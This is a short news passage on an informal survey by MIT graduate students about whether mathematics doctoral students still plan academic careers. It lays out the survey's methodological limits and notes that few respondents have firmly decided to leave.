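Brandenberger and colleagues, who are themselves graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warn that the survey is informal. They sent it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying in mathematics did not mention AI, although it followed one that did, and worries about research funding may have influenced some answers. It also recorded only the direction of the change, so someone whose estimate had dropped from 60 to 55 percent counts the same as someone who had given up.

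Few of the respondents quoted in the survey said they had definitely decided to leave. One intended to carry on for now and change career if necessary. A doctoral student loses little by waiting, because the degree is already under way and the next decision comes when it ends. Applications for academic posts over the winter of 2026 to 2027 will be the first sign of how many acted on their doubts.
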